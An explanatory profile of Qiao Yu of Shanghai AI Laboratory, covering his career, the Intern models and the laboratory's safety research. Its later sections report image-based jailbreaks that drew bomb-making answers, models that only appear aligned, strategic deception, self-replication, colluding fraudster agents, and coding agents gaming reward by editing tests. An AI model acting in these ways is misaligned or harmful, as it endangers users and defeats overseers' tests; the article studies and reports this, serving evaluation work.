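# Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory: general models, safety evaluation and alignment

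## Qiao Yu's career and post at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Qiao Yu (乔宇) is a computer-vision researcher and a leading scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Qiao is the family name, and English-language papers use the order Yu Qiao. The laboratory builds the Intern series of AI models and studies the harm such models can do. Qiao has co-written papers on both subjects and has spoken publicly about how to test models for safety.

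AI safety researchers have reason to be interested in that combination. In Britain, a government institute tests models that companies have built. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, the people who build models and the people who test them work for the same organization and sometimes write papers together. This helps testers report faults directly to the people who train the next model, but it also gives the laboratory a motive to be lenient when it evaluates its own models.

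A general model, or foundation model, is a single model that developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks. Developers used to build a separate system for each task. Safety evaluation means testing what harmful things a model can or will do, without changing the model. Alignment means training or steering a model to behave as people intend, which includes refusing harmful requests.

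One of the laboratory's own tests illustrates the difference between safety evaluation and alignment. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 review of Chinese institutions that do work like that of foreign AI safety institutes, describes the test, MM-SafetyBench, which is for models that take in images as well as text. A user might ask such a model how to make a bomb and attach either a picture of a bomb or an unrelated picture. The researchers found that the bomb picture made models more likely to give the instructions. Counting those failures is safety evaluation, which does not change the model. Developers would be doing alignment if they then collected pairs of replies to such questions, marked the refusal in each pair as the better reply, and trained the model on them. They would have to test the model again to find out whether the training had worked.

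### From Chongqing to Shanghai

Short profiles of Qiao differ on his early posts, and the best authority on them is a former employer, the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. According to its list of former members, MMLab's *People / Alumni*, Qiao took bachelor's and master's degrees in engineering at Chongqing University and then a doctorate at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. His entry in a computer-science bibliography, dblp's *Yu Qiao 0001*, dates the doctorate to 2006. He was a postdoctoral fellow at MMLab from 2006 to 2007, then moved to the University of Tokyo. His interests at the time included computer vision, handwriting recognition and statistical learning.

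The remaining disagreement, over the Tokyo post, is small. MMLab places it in the Graduate School of Frontier Sciences, while dblp places it in the Graduate School of Information Science and Technology. Both may be right if Qiao moved from one school to the other. labindex's *Yu Qiao (乔宇)*, an undated online profile, omits the Tokyo post, so a reader would think Qiao went directly from Hong Kong to mainland China.

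He next joined the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, a branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a research professor. MMLab also lists him as a director there, probably of a unit within the institutes. According to labindex, he founded a Shenzhen offshoot of MMLab. His start date at the institutes is uncertain, but labindex lists him as a 2012 winner of the Academy's Lu Jiaxi award for young researchers, which suggests he was on its staff by then.

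Qiao made his name in Shenzhen with methods for recognising faces and actions. A Chinese-language biography that the University of Hong Kong (HKU) posted for a forum in 2024 lists the main ones as trajectory-based features and a temporal segment model for video, center loss, and a cascaded detector that handles several tasks at once. Center loss, for example, is used to train face-recognition networks, which turn each photograph into a list of numbers. It adds a penalty that grows with the distance between a photograph's numbers and the average for the same person. This brings the numbers for one person's photographs closer together, so the system can tell people apart more reliably. According to the biography, Huawei, ZTE, Tencent and SenseTime have used his techniques, and he has more than 40 patents and a first prize for technical invention from Guangdong province. The biography's text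 names Dr Qiao Yu, but HKU's page lists it under another speaker, Yi Ma, evidently through a misprint.

Qiao kept his post in Shenzhen when he moved to Shanghai. His author biography in *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of methods for making models work on kinds of data absent from their training, describes him as a professor at both Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shenzhen institutes. dblp still lists both affiliations as current and only the University of Tokyo as a former one.

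Qiao's publication record needs to be read with care because his name is common. dblp lists at least five other researchers called Yu Qiao, including one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in the same city, and one in an artificial intelligence department at Kyung Hee University in South Korea. It may still misattribute some papers. Qiao's entry includes 2025 papers on drivers' eye movements, written with people who are not his usual co-authors. These could well be the work of a namesake, and only the affiliation printed on each paper can settle the question.

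By 2025 dblp listed 138 journal articles and 425 conference papers under this entry. Nobody could have led that much work in detail, and a name on an author list is weak evidence of what that person contributed. The papers do show the range of research Qiao has been involved in. In 2025 alone, Qiao co-authored the paper that introduced InternVL3, one of the laboratory's general models, and the paper on SPA-VL, a dataset for training models that handle images to answer safely.

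### Leading scientist and assistant director

Qiao has had two titles in Shanghai. "Leading scientist" (领军科学家) is a senior research rank. HKU's page gives the same title to Lin Dahua, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who trained at MMLab until 2006, the year Qiao arrived there. "Assistant director" (主任助理) is a management post that normally ranks below deputy director (副主任) in Chinese institutions. The Chinese is closer to "assistant to the director", so English readers may think the position is more independent than it is.

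Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the laboratory's director and chief scientist, ranks above both. According to his Tsinghua University staff page, *Bowen Zhou*, he spent 14 years at IBM, where he became chief scientist of the Watson Group, and then four years at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where he ran its cloud and AI business. The page dates his directorship from 1 April 2024. *Profile*, an account of the laboratory by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, puts the change in July, probably because Zhou gave his inaugural speech that month at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Zhou still had both titles on 12 September 2026, when he spoke about AI and scientific discovery at the city's Pujiang Innovation Forum. The speech was published as Zhou (2026), *“AGI4S六问”之再思考*.

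There is less evidence for Qiao. Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, introduced him as "Leading Scientist and Assistant Director" in its account of a forum it ran at WAIC on 5 July 2024, where he spoke about safety evaluation. HKU's biography gives him the same two titles but does not reliably show when he held them. It credits him with about 26,000 citations, fewer than the 35,000 in the *Domain Generalization* biography, so the text is probably older than the 2024 forum for which HKU used it. If so, Qiao was assistant director for some time before Zhou took over. labindex, whose profile was online in June 2026, describes him only as lead scientist, but a brief profile could omit the second title even if he still held the post. Qiao was therefore certainly assistant director in July 2024, but it is unconfirmed whether he still was in December 2026.

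Neither title makes Qiao the head of the laboratory's safety work. At the 2024 forum, Concordia AI introduced Shao Jing (邵婧) as head of the large model safety team and Wang Yingchun (王迎春) as deputy director of the governance research centre. Rank may also be a poor guide to who leads a project. In an interview with Fan and Jiang (2026), *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, Zhou described academic committees that younger researchers choose among themselves and that decide on research directions, how to divide resources and the assessment of results. Zhou also described a doctoral student whose proposal the laboratory took up and who then led a larger team than some senior researchers have.

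Qiao is a research leader, not a government official. His employers have been universities and state-funded research institutes. His state honours, such as a place on the science ministry's list of young and middle-aged innovation leaders, recognise him as a scientist and give him no authority over policy.

### The laboratory and its two tasks

Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory at the close of WAIC in 2020. The municipal government funds it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* adds that it may also receive national funding, especially if it is a "national laboratory", the highest class of research institution in China, as unofficial reports claim. Fan and Jiang called it a national-level strategic force in science and technology, which is consistent with those reports but doesn't confirm them. MERICS counts it among China's "New R&D Institutes" and says such state-backed laboratories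 distinguish China from the United States, where large technology companies drive AI development.

The laboratory's first director was Tang Xiao'ou (汤晓鸥), founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, who died in late 2023. Tang had also supervised research at MMLab in Hong Kong, and at least two of the laboratory's leading scientists in its early years, Qiao and Lin, came from the same group. All three specialized in vision, which helps explain why models that work with images have been so prominent in the laboratory's output.

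The laboratory says it exists to support China's AI industry and to be a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that safety is not its stated focus, but lists a good deal of safety research it has done. In 2022, under Tang, the laboratory opened OpenEGLab, an online governance platform with a database of AI rules and a trial version of model testing. The platform showed little activity in 2024.

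Zhou has made safety more prominent in how the laboratory describes itself. In the 2024 inaugural speech he called for AI investment to shift towards safety, and he promoted the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should rise in step with capability. By July 2026 he was comparing this to climbing a mountain. He told Fan and Jiang that people used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he preferred to think of a climb in which each step up has to land on firm ground and fear of falling is no reason to stand still. The comparison leaves out the hard case, in which a developer can have a more capable model now or a better-tested one later. What an institute does in that case depends more on its budget and release decisions than on its principles.

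### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

In late 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, support research and standards, and deal with their counterparts abroad. Other countries followed. China was absent when the institutes first met as a network in November 2024, and foreign governments that wanted a Chinese partner had to work out which organisation to approach.

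*Chinese AISI Counterparts* attempted to answer that question, and judged Shanghai AI Laboratory one of the five most promising institutions. It recommended the laboratory for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation, but noted that there were few examples of such cooperation so far. The other four were the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; a policy institute at Tsinghua University; and TC260, a national standards committee.

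In July 2024 Shanghai announced a Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported that it combined the governance research centre of Qiao's laboratory with a municipal centre for information security testing. Beijing opened a similar institute in September. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* speculated that the Shanghai body was one of several candidates to become the official national AI safety institute.

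The government did not choose among them. In February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a "research network", which is more accurate than "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition whose main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Its leaders say it has the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. Its best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy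 scholar Xue Lan, and its address is at Tsinghua.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member, but this gives Qiao no personal office in the association. Unlike the British and American institutes, the association did not test models itself as of mid-2025. Its member institutions do that work, and Singer and colleagues name Shanghai AI Laboratory as one of three that had already done a substantial amount of it. The three institutions' tests ranged from checks for content that the government considers harmful to China's image to checks on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues also warn that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

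## General models and the Intern series

Early in his career, Qiao worked on systems that each did one task. In *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016), Wang, Xiong, Wang and colleagues trained a network to name the action in a video. Earlier networks usually processed one frame or a short run of frames, but a few frames of an athlete's run-up do not show whether a jump or a throw will follow. The team divided each video into equal segments, took a short snippet from each, scored the snippets separately and averaged the scores. This let the network cover a whole video while processing only a small part of it. It named 94.2% of actions correctly on UCF101, a benchmark with 101 kinds of action. Qiao is fourth of the seven authors, followed by Lin Dahua and Tang Xiao'ou, who also went on to Shanghai AI Laboratory.

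### From one task to many

Shao, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to move beyond single-task systems in *INTERN*, the paper that gave the series its name. They trained a vision model in stages, first on a broad mix of images and text, then as several experts in different types of task, and finally as one generalist that combined them. Developers could then adapt the generalist to a new task with little data. The team tested it on 26 datasets for classifying images, detecting objects, outlining them and estimating depth. When adapted with 10% of a dataset's training examples, it usually did better than comparable models trained on all of them. Qiao is the last author, a position often held by a senior supervisor in computer-vision papers. The first author, Shao Jing, later headed the laboratory's large model safety team.

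Qiao is also the last author of *InternImage* (2022), by Wang, Dai, Chen and colleagues. By then, most of the largest vision models were transformers, the design behind language models, and the team wanted to know whether the older convolutional design could also be scaled up. InternImage learns which nearby points to use when processing each point in an image, instead of using a fixed grid of pixels as an ordinary convolution does. Its largest version, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), set a record of 65.4 on the object-detection benchmark COCO.

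In *InternVL* (2023), Chen, Wu, Wang and colleagues enlarged the image network to 6 billion parameters and trained it to match pictures with text, so that a language model could use its output. Multimodal models of the time usually joined a very large language model to a much smaller image network. Qiao is the second-to-last author, before Dai Jifeng.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), by Cai, Cao, Chen and colleagues, describes text models of up to 20 billion parameters. The team trained them first on passages of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on passages of 32,000. The trained models could find a sentence hidden in a text of 200,000 tokens. Most of the author list is alphabetical, but three senior researchers, Qiu Xipeng, Qiao and Lin Dahua, are listed out of order at the end.

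### Who leads the series

Dai is the last author on InternVL, and Lin is the last author on InternLM2. This later evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Qiao oversees the Intern series, which a reader could draw from the 2021 and 2022 papers alone.

Rank is even harder to infer from the author lists of the newest models. The report on the laboratory's trillion-parameter model, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), includes Qiao among well over 150 names, but it gives no roles and lists the names in reverse alphabetical order, so Bai Lei is last only because of his surname. The report on the next model, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), lists Zhou Bowen, Lin, Bai and Chen Kai but not Qiao. He did co-author a 2026 paper on MinerU2.5-Pro, the software that the team used to extract text and figures from scientific PDFs.

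The papers on individual components are more informative because their author order is usually meaningful. Chen is the last author on the papers behind two of the main training methods in Intern-S2-Preview, one for learning from page images and one for balancing different tasks. Zhou is the second-to-last author on the original paper about the model's add-on memory. Qiao is not listed on any of these three papers.

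Official statements do not establish whether Qiao directs the Intern series. Shanghai AI Laboratory's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Intern Large Models*, credits the series to the laboratory as a whole, and neither of Qiao's two titles there mentions Intern. The evidence best supports describing him as a senior author of the vision models that began the series and a co-author of several later ones. He may have had a management role that author lists don't record, but there is no good evidence that he directs the entire series.

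### A trillion parameters, eight experts at a time

The laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro on 4 February 2026. The model takes in text, images and time series (sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or seismic signals). The team made it by copying and expanding the parts of its 2025 predecessor, Intern-S1.

An "expert" in the trillion-parameter science model is a small sub-network inside a layer, and nobody assigns it a field. A router, another small network, chooses eight of the 512 experts for every token, so one sentence may pass through many different sets. If E_i(x) is expert i's output for token x and p_i is the weight that the router gives it, the layer's output is the sum of p_i · E_i(x) over the eight. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) gives the right numbers but misleadingly compares the design to 512 top experts from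 various fields, of whom the eight most suitable work on each problem.

This saves computation because the other 504 experts aren't used for that token. About 22 billion of the trillion parameters, or 2.2%, are active for each token. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so each token takes about 44 billion operations instead of 2 trillion. The design doesn't save memory in the same way, since the next token may be routed to any of the experts and the computer has to keep them all available.

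In ordinary routing, popular experts can overload the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. The Intern-S1-Pro team therefore split the experts into eight groups, one per device, and had the router pick the best expert from each group instead of the best eight overall. This gives every device the same amount of work. The model is four times the size of Intern-S1, but training was only about 20% less efficient.

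The team also tested whether a large general model can beat a specialist by comparing Intern-S1-Pro with a biology model trained on the same underlying data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 over 21 tasks and the biology model averaged 39.24, though the biology model did much better on some tasks, such as sorting RNA molecules into families (63.09 against 34.50).

### Training Intern-S2-Preview

The laboratory's next large model, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, has fewer than half as many parameters as its predecessor. It came out during WAIC in July 2026, and the technical report followed in August.

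That report doesn't name the model from which training began. It was probably Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The laboratory built a smaller version, with 35 billion parameters, by continuing to train Qwen3.5, according to that version's model card, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives the large Qwen3.5 model's size as 397 billion parameters, the same as the large Intern model's. The laboratory hasn't confirmed that the 397B version also came from Qwen3.5, so this remains an inference, but the matching sizes are unlikely to be a coincidence.

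As the Intern-S2-Preview team describes it, training had four stages:

1. **Continued pre-training.** The model read scientific text and also learned from pictures of whole pages. Given the first part of a page, it had to pick out the features of the next patch from a set of alternatives. This preserves tables, equations and layout that text extraction can lose. The team also kept PDF pages with their figures in place, but only where seeing the figures made the text easier to predict.
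2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model imitated good answers on subjects from conversation to specialised science. Intern-S1-Pro and other open models wrote many of the reasoning examples, which language models and human experts then checked.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The team trained two separate copies, one for reasoning and one for agent work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. The reasoning copy wrote several answers to each question, and each answer earned its own score minus the average score of the others. If one answer in four is right, it gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. Training then makes the better answers more likely.
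4. **Distillation.** A single student model learned from both copies. The student wrote an answer and the relevant teacher rated every token, raising the probability of those that the teacher thought likelier than the student did.

For the agent copy, the team drew on seven public collections with about 215,000 coding and terminal tasks in total. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat by finding the solution in a project's history or changing the tests. To prevent this, the team removed solutions and old project history from the agent's workspace and restored the original tests before grading.

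### An add-on memory

Memory Decoder is a way to teach the model a new subject without changing the model itself. The technical report calls it a separate extension. *397B参数追平万亿模型，上海AI Lab发布科学智能体新基座* (2026), an article by the trade outlet QbitAI that NetEase carried, instead presents it as half of the model's architecture, with a design called Mobius as the other half. The report doesn't mention Mobius, and the laboratory has a separate model called Intern-S2-Mobius, so the article may have merged two projects.

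The memory is a small language model trained on one field. For each point in a set of expert answers, the team looked up similar points elsewhere in the set and noted which tokens came next. The memory learned to reproduce both those predictions and the correct answers, so it does not need to search the examples during use.

The main model and the memory then read the same text side by side, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. A small router combines them:

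p_final = (1 − λ) · p_S2 + λ · p_mem

Here p_S2 is the main model's probability, p_mem is the memory's, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the router sets separately for each token. If the main model gives a token a probability of 0.4, the memory gives it 0.8, and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The team trained the router to favour a high λ on questions in the memory's field and a low λ on other questions.

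Adding a biology memory of 4 billion parameters raised the average score on Biology-Instructions, a benchmark on DNA, RNA and proteins, from 56.92 to 60.32. Scores rose on 14 of the 21 tasks and fell on seven, including four of the five protein tasks. Scores on general and multimodal benchmarks stayed close to those of the original model.

### How good the models are

The Intern-S2-Preview team compared the main model, without the memory, with seven other models. The table gives six of the results. If the inference about the base model is right, the Qwen column also shows roughly the model's starting performance.

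| Benchmark | Subject | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Qwen3.5-397B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP20 | Crystal structures | 67.88 | 6.15 | 16.75 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and proteins | 56.92 | 4.49 | 13.87 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MolecularIQ | Molecular structure | 61.49 | 41.48 | 76.41 (GPT-5.5) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 49.11 | 46.35 | 56.21 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
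| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 67.42 | 51.30 | 84.60 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.75 | 87.80 | 91.00 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Intern-S1-Pro is far ahead on crystal structures and biological sequences, but behind the best American models on programming and general knowledge. Its largest leads are probably due in large part to training on similar tasks. It was trained on the data that accompany Biology-Instructions, and MP20, which the team calls an internal evaluation set, comes with 27,136 training examples. A general model that hasn't been trained on these formats is at a disadvantage. The scores are good evidence that training on such tasks works, but weaker evidence that the model understands science better than its rivals.

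The laboratory also ran most of the comparison itself. The model card, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, names the three testing toolkits, at least one of which the laboratory developed. Test conditions can greatly affect scores. On SciReasoner, a broad science benchmark, the February model's report gives GPT-5.2 a score of 13.6, while the August report gives GPT-5.5 61.15. Gemini's score rose about as sharply between versions. Both companies' models improved in those months, but so large a jump on the same benchmark suggests that the laboratory changed how it ran or scored the test. If so, the February model's apparent 40-point lead over its rivals is weak evidence that it was the better model.

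Stronger models have appeared since. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a September report on another of the laboratory's models, lists a score of 90.2 for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Intern scored 67.42, but the comparison is approximate because the tests used different software.

Atria Dawn Preview is a 744-billion-parameter model outside the Intern series. Zhao Guangli (2026) reported in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* that the laboratory built it on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The contact addresses in the model's technical report are at Fudan University. The model scored highest among the models compared on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find software vulnerabilities, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders.

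The non-preview version of Intern-S2 was available by September. According to Zhao, it matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on benchmarks that require long mathematical proofs. In October it helped prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a long-standing problem in dynamical systems, and the proof passed formal verification, according to Leiphone's *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程* (2026). It appears to be the series' latest flagship as of December 2026.

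### No safety tests in the model reports

Neither *Intern-S1-Pro* nor *Intern-S2-Preview* contains a safety evaluation. Together they cover dozens of benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and other skills, but none measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or could help someone make a weapon.

The Intern-S2-Preview team included examples for "safety alignment" in its fine-tuning data and filtered unsafe material out of the workflows from which it built general agent tasks. But its report doesn't give the number of safety examples or test their effect. The report describes how well the model designs proteins, but not how it responds to a request for a toxin. The laboratory publishes frontier risk reports separately, so these models may have been tested elsewhere.

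This matters more for open-weight models, because the laboratory cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Memory Decoder also complicates safety testing, because it changes the main model's answers while leaving the model itself frozen. Where λ is high, the memory largely decides the next token and could outweigh a refusal, so a safety test of the main model alone would not cover the combination. The laboratory's first published example is a memory for biology.

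## Safety evaluation at WAIC and in the laboratory's tests

On 5 July 2024, Qiao spoke in the safety testing session of the forum that Concordia AI ran during WAIC, alongside Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. According to Concordia AI's summary, Qiao described the laboratory's work on test sets for models that handle both images and text, and its research on multi-agent alignment, which tries to make several AI systems behave as people intend when they interact with one another. Concordia AI put recordings of the forum on YouTube, but its written summary has only a few sentences on Qiao's talk.

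### What Qiao argued

In the panel discussion that followed, Qiao said that people's understanding of the risks of large models was still limited. He called for more rigorous methods and tools to assess them, and for international cooperation.

The summary doesn't explain how these points connect, but the reasoning can be inferred. If developers don't know how a model is likely to fail, they can't write questions that cover its failures, and a good score may mean that the test missed the problem. More rigorous testers would look for failures nobody has listed and check whether a model gets the same verdict when they ask in a different way. Cooperation matters because one country's results are of little use to another if the two use the same words to mean different things. Meserole, who also called for cooperation, gave the example of "red-teaming", which usually means attacking a model on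 purpose to find its faults.

This was uncontroversial on the panel, which broadly agreed that existing tests were improvised and inadequate. The panel also discussed who should do the testing. Wei argued that outside testers provide a public good and can lower companies' safety costs. Concordia AI reports no view from Qiao on this question.

Qiao also told the forum that the laboratory belonged to a group under the Cyber Security Association of China. The group was drafting a standard on "process and rules for generative AI safety evaluations". Such a standard could set how testers choose questions, record answers and report results, which would make evaluations easier to compare. But if the risks are as poorly understood as Qiao said, a standard written early could lock in weak methods. The draft standard's scope is hard to judge from its title, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means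 both safety and security.

The public record of Qiao's views at WAIC comes from this one occasion, with no comparable account known for 2023, 2025 or 2026. In 2025, Zhou Bowen presented the laboratory's safety work in a keynote, according to Concordia AI's recap of that year's conference, *Special Edition* (2025).

The World Internet Conference, which is separate from WAIC, also lists a Qiao Yu among the experts and contributors to its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). It gives his affiliation as the Shanghai Innovation Institute, so he may be the same man in another post or a namesake. The report says it does not represent the position of any individual, so it is not evidence of his own views.

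### Two early tests

Qiao had already co-written two 2023 papers that show why he wanted better methods. Both reported that a model could pass one safety test and fail a similar-looking one.

Qiao is the last author of *MM-SafetyBench*, the test that paired harmful questions, such as how to make a bomb, with pictures. The team collected 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, ranging from fraud and malware to legal and financial advice. They moved the key phrase of each question, such as the name of a weapon, from the text into an image, so that the text referred only to the thing in the picture. Each question had three versions of the image: a generated picture, the phrase written out, and the two combined. The team tested 12 models on the resulting 5,040 pairs of text and image.

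The pictures often drew unsafe answers even when the underlying language model had safety training. This is probably because developers taught the language model to refuse harmful text and then attached an image network, so it had little practice at refusing when the harmful part was in a picture. The team found that adding a written safety instruction to the prompt made models more resistant. The instruction is easy to add, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. The benchmark's average score can mislead because it mixes help with serious crimes and much milder failures, such as overconfident financial advice.

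*Fake Alignment*, by Wang Yixu, Teng Yan and colleagues, tested whether models understand safety or have only learned to sound safe. Qiao is a co-author, as is Wang Yingchun of the laboratory's governance research centre. The team put the same safety issues to 14 models as both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Picking the safe option should be easy for a model that understands why the others are harmful, but several models whose open-ended answers looked safe did much worse on the multiple-choice questions.

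The team proposed one score for how often the two results agree and a stricter one that gives credit only when both are safe. Suppose a model writes a safe reply to 95 questions out of 100, picks the safe option on 60, and does both on 58. It would score 95 on an ordinary open-ended test but 58 on the stricter measure.

Some models may simply be bad at multiple-choice questions, so the team also compared the two formats on ordinary knowledge questions. The gap may matter even though people mostly talk to chatbots in open-ended conversation. A model that always replies safely there is safe for them even if it fails a quiz, but a model that has only memorised the style of a refusal may fail when a question comes in an unfamiliar form, such as the pictures in *MM-SafetyBench*.

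The models in both papers are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the warning about relying on a single test format still applies.

### Yellow lines and red lines

By 2025 the laboratory was also testing for much more severe harms. At WAIC that July it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, as a guide for developers of general models. The framework puts the laboratory's AI-45° Law into practice by setting red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings based on threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

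The lines divide models into three zones, each with its own advice to the developer:

- **Green:** release the model as normal and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** strengthen the safeguards and control how people can use the model.
- **Red:** suspend development, release or both until the risk is under control.

The framework bases its lines on where a model will operate, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model would need to be able to do. For a cyberattack, these might be a hospital's network, a criminal gang, and the skill to find and exploit a software flaw. The same model could be less dangerous behind a company's filters than on the gang's own computers, so testing its skill alone is not enough to determine how risky it is.

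### No red line crossed in 2025

Shanghai AI Lab published its first set of tests alongside the framework, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None crossed a red line, but the results varied a good deal between risks.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Tested again in version 1.5 (February 2026) |
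|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Strategic deception | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models | No |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | No |

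The collusion test is the closest to the multi-agent work that Qiao had described a year earlier. The team set up a simulated social network with 10 fraudsters and 100 ordinary users, all played by language models. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41% of the users when they could coordinate and 17% when they had to work separately, so testing one agent at a time would have missed more than half of the damage. The figures may not carry over to people, since every victim was a copy of the same Qwen model. The team did not assign collusion a risk zone because the risk depends on people and society as well as on what a model can do.

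The finding that no model crossed a red line is weaker than it sounds. The laboratory acknowledged that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than its testers did. In some areas it had no studies of how much a model helps a real person do harm, so it relied on benchmark scores. It also called its thresholds preliminary. Safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models.

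A yellow result has little practical effect either. Most of the models tested for persuasion were rated yellow, which under the framework means they needed stronger safeguards and controlled release. But they were already on the market, and the laboratory has no authority over the companies that made them.

### Persuasion and bad training data in version 1.5

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the test report under the same title. It covers 13 models available by the end of January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The overview table describes each test but, unlike the 2025 table, assigns no zones, so it is harder to tell whether newer models are closer to the lines.

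In the persuasion tests, ten of the models tried to persuade another language model. In the first experiment, they moved its opinion in the intended direction in 82% to 99% of cases, though even a small shift counted as a success. In the second, they tried to influence how it voted and succeeded in 65% to 94% of cases. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate in the first experiment and the highest in the second, so a single ranking of the models by persuasiveness would be misleading.

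None of these results measures the effect on people. An earlier experiment measured it through conversations on nine controversial topics and found that more capable models were generally more persuasive. Version 1.5 summarises that experiment but tests the persuasiveness of the ten newer models only on another model. Its strong results are a reason to repeat the human study.

The team also trained two Qwen models to resist persuasion. They started with 9,566 records of human behaviour, had GPT-4o add reasoning in the style of people with different personalities, and rewarded the models for holding their position. Liu and colleagues report that this cut the smaller model's average change of opinion by 62%, though the eight scores in their table give about 60%. The larger model's fell by 49%. The training could protect an AI agent from a manipulative one, but it does not make a persuasive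 model less persuasive to people.

Another experiment tested how bad training data affects honesty. The team fine-tuned four open-weight models on a fixed set of good examples mixed with faulty medical answers, which made up between 1% and 50% of the data. They then asked each model a question neutrally, to establish what it treated as true, and asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to lie. A model counted as dishonest if it contradicted its earlier answer.

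Even when only 1% of the examples were faulty, dishonesty reportedly rose by about 30 percentage points for a large Qwen model and 24 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS. The honesty test was not about medicine, although all the faulty examples were, so the models had learned more than wrong medical facts. Reducing the share of faulty examples from 50% to 1% lowered dishonesty but did not eliminate it.

Still, the faulty examples may not account for the whole rise. The figures compare each model with its state before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. The team included a control group trained only on the good examples, and a comparison with that group would better measure the effect of the faulty 1%.

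### The missing Intern models

Neither test report lists Qiao as an author. The 2025 report names Zhou as scientific director and Shao Jing and Lu Chaochao as overall technical leads. All three are also authors of version 1.5. Concordia AI carried out the 2025 tests on biology and chemistry.

Neither report tests an Intern model. Timing is enough to explain why the newest models are missing, since Intern-S1-Pro came out on 4 February 2026, four days after the cut-off for version 1.5. But its predecessor, Intern-S1, had been available since 2025. By testing only other developers' models, the laboratory avoids judging its own work, but people who download an Intern model learn nothing about its risks from these reports.

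The gap matters most in biology. The 2025 tests could not rule out a yellow result there for most models, and version 1.5 did not revisit the area. Yet the laboratory's own models are especially strong on biological tasks, and it has since published an add-on memory for them. At the 2024 forum, Shao predicted that AI's risks would intensify in specialised fields such as science.

### What outsiders made of the tests

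*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the clearest outside judgement. It called the framework and first test report a significant step forward for China, where earlier work had paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception, but it considered Chinese risk evaluation still far less developed than work in the United States and Britain. The article draws on an earlier paper by the same authors, apparently the one by Singer and colleagues, so the two should probably count as one opinion.

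AI Frontiers also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw the laboratory's choice of risks and methods converging with American and British practice. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, for part of its work. This is modest progress towards the comparable tests that Qiao and Meserole had asked for. Concordia AI called the framework China's first comprehensive one of its kind, but its praise carries less weight because it co-authored the framework.

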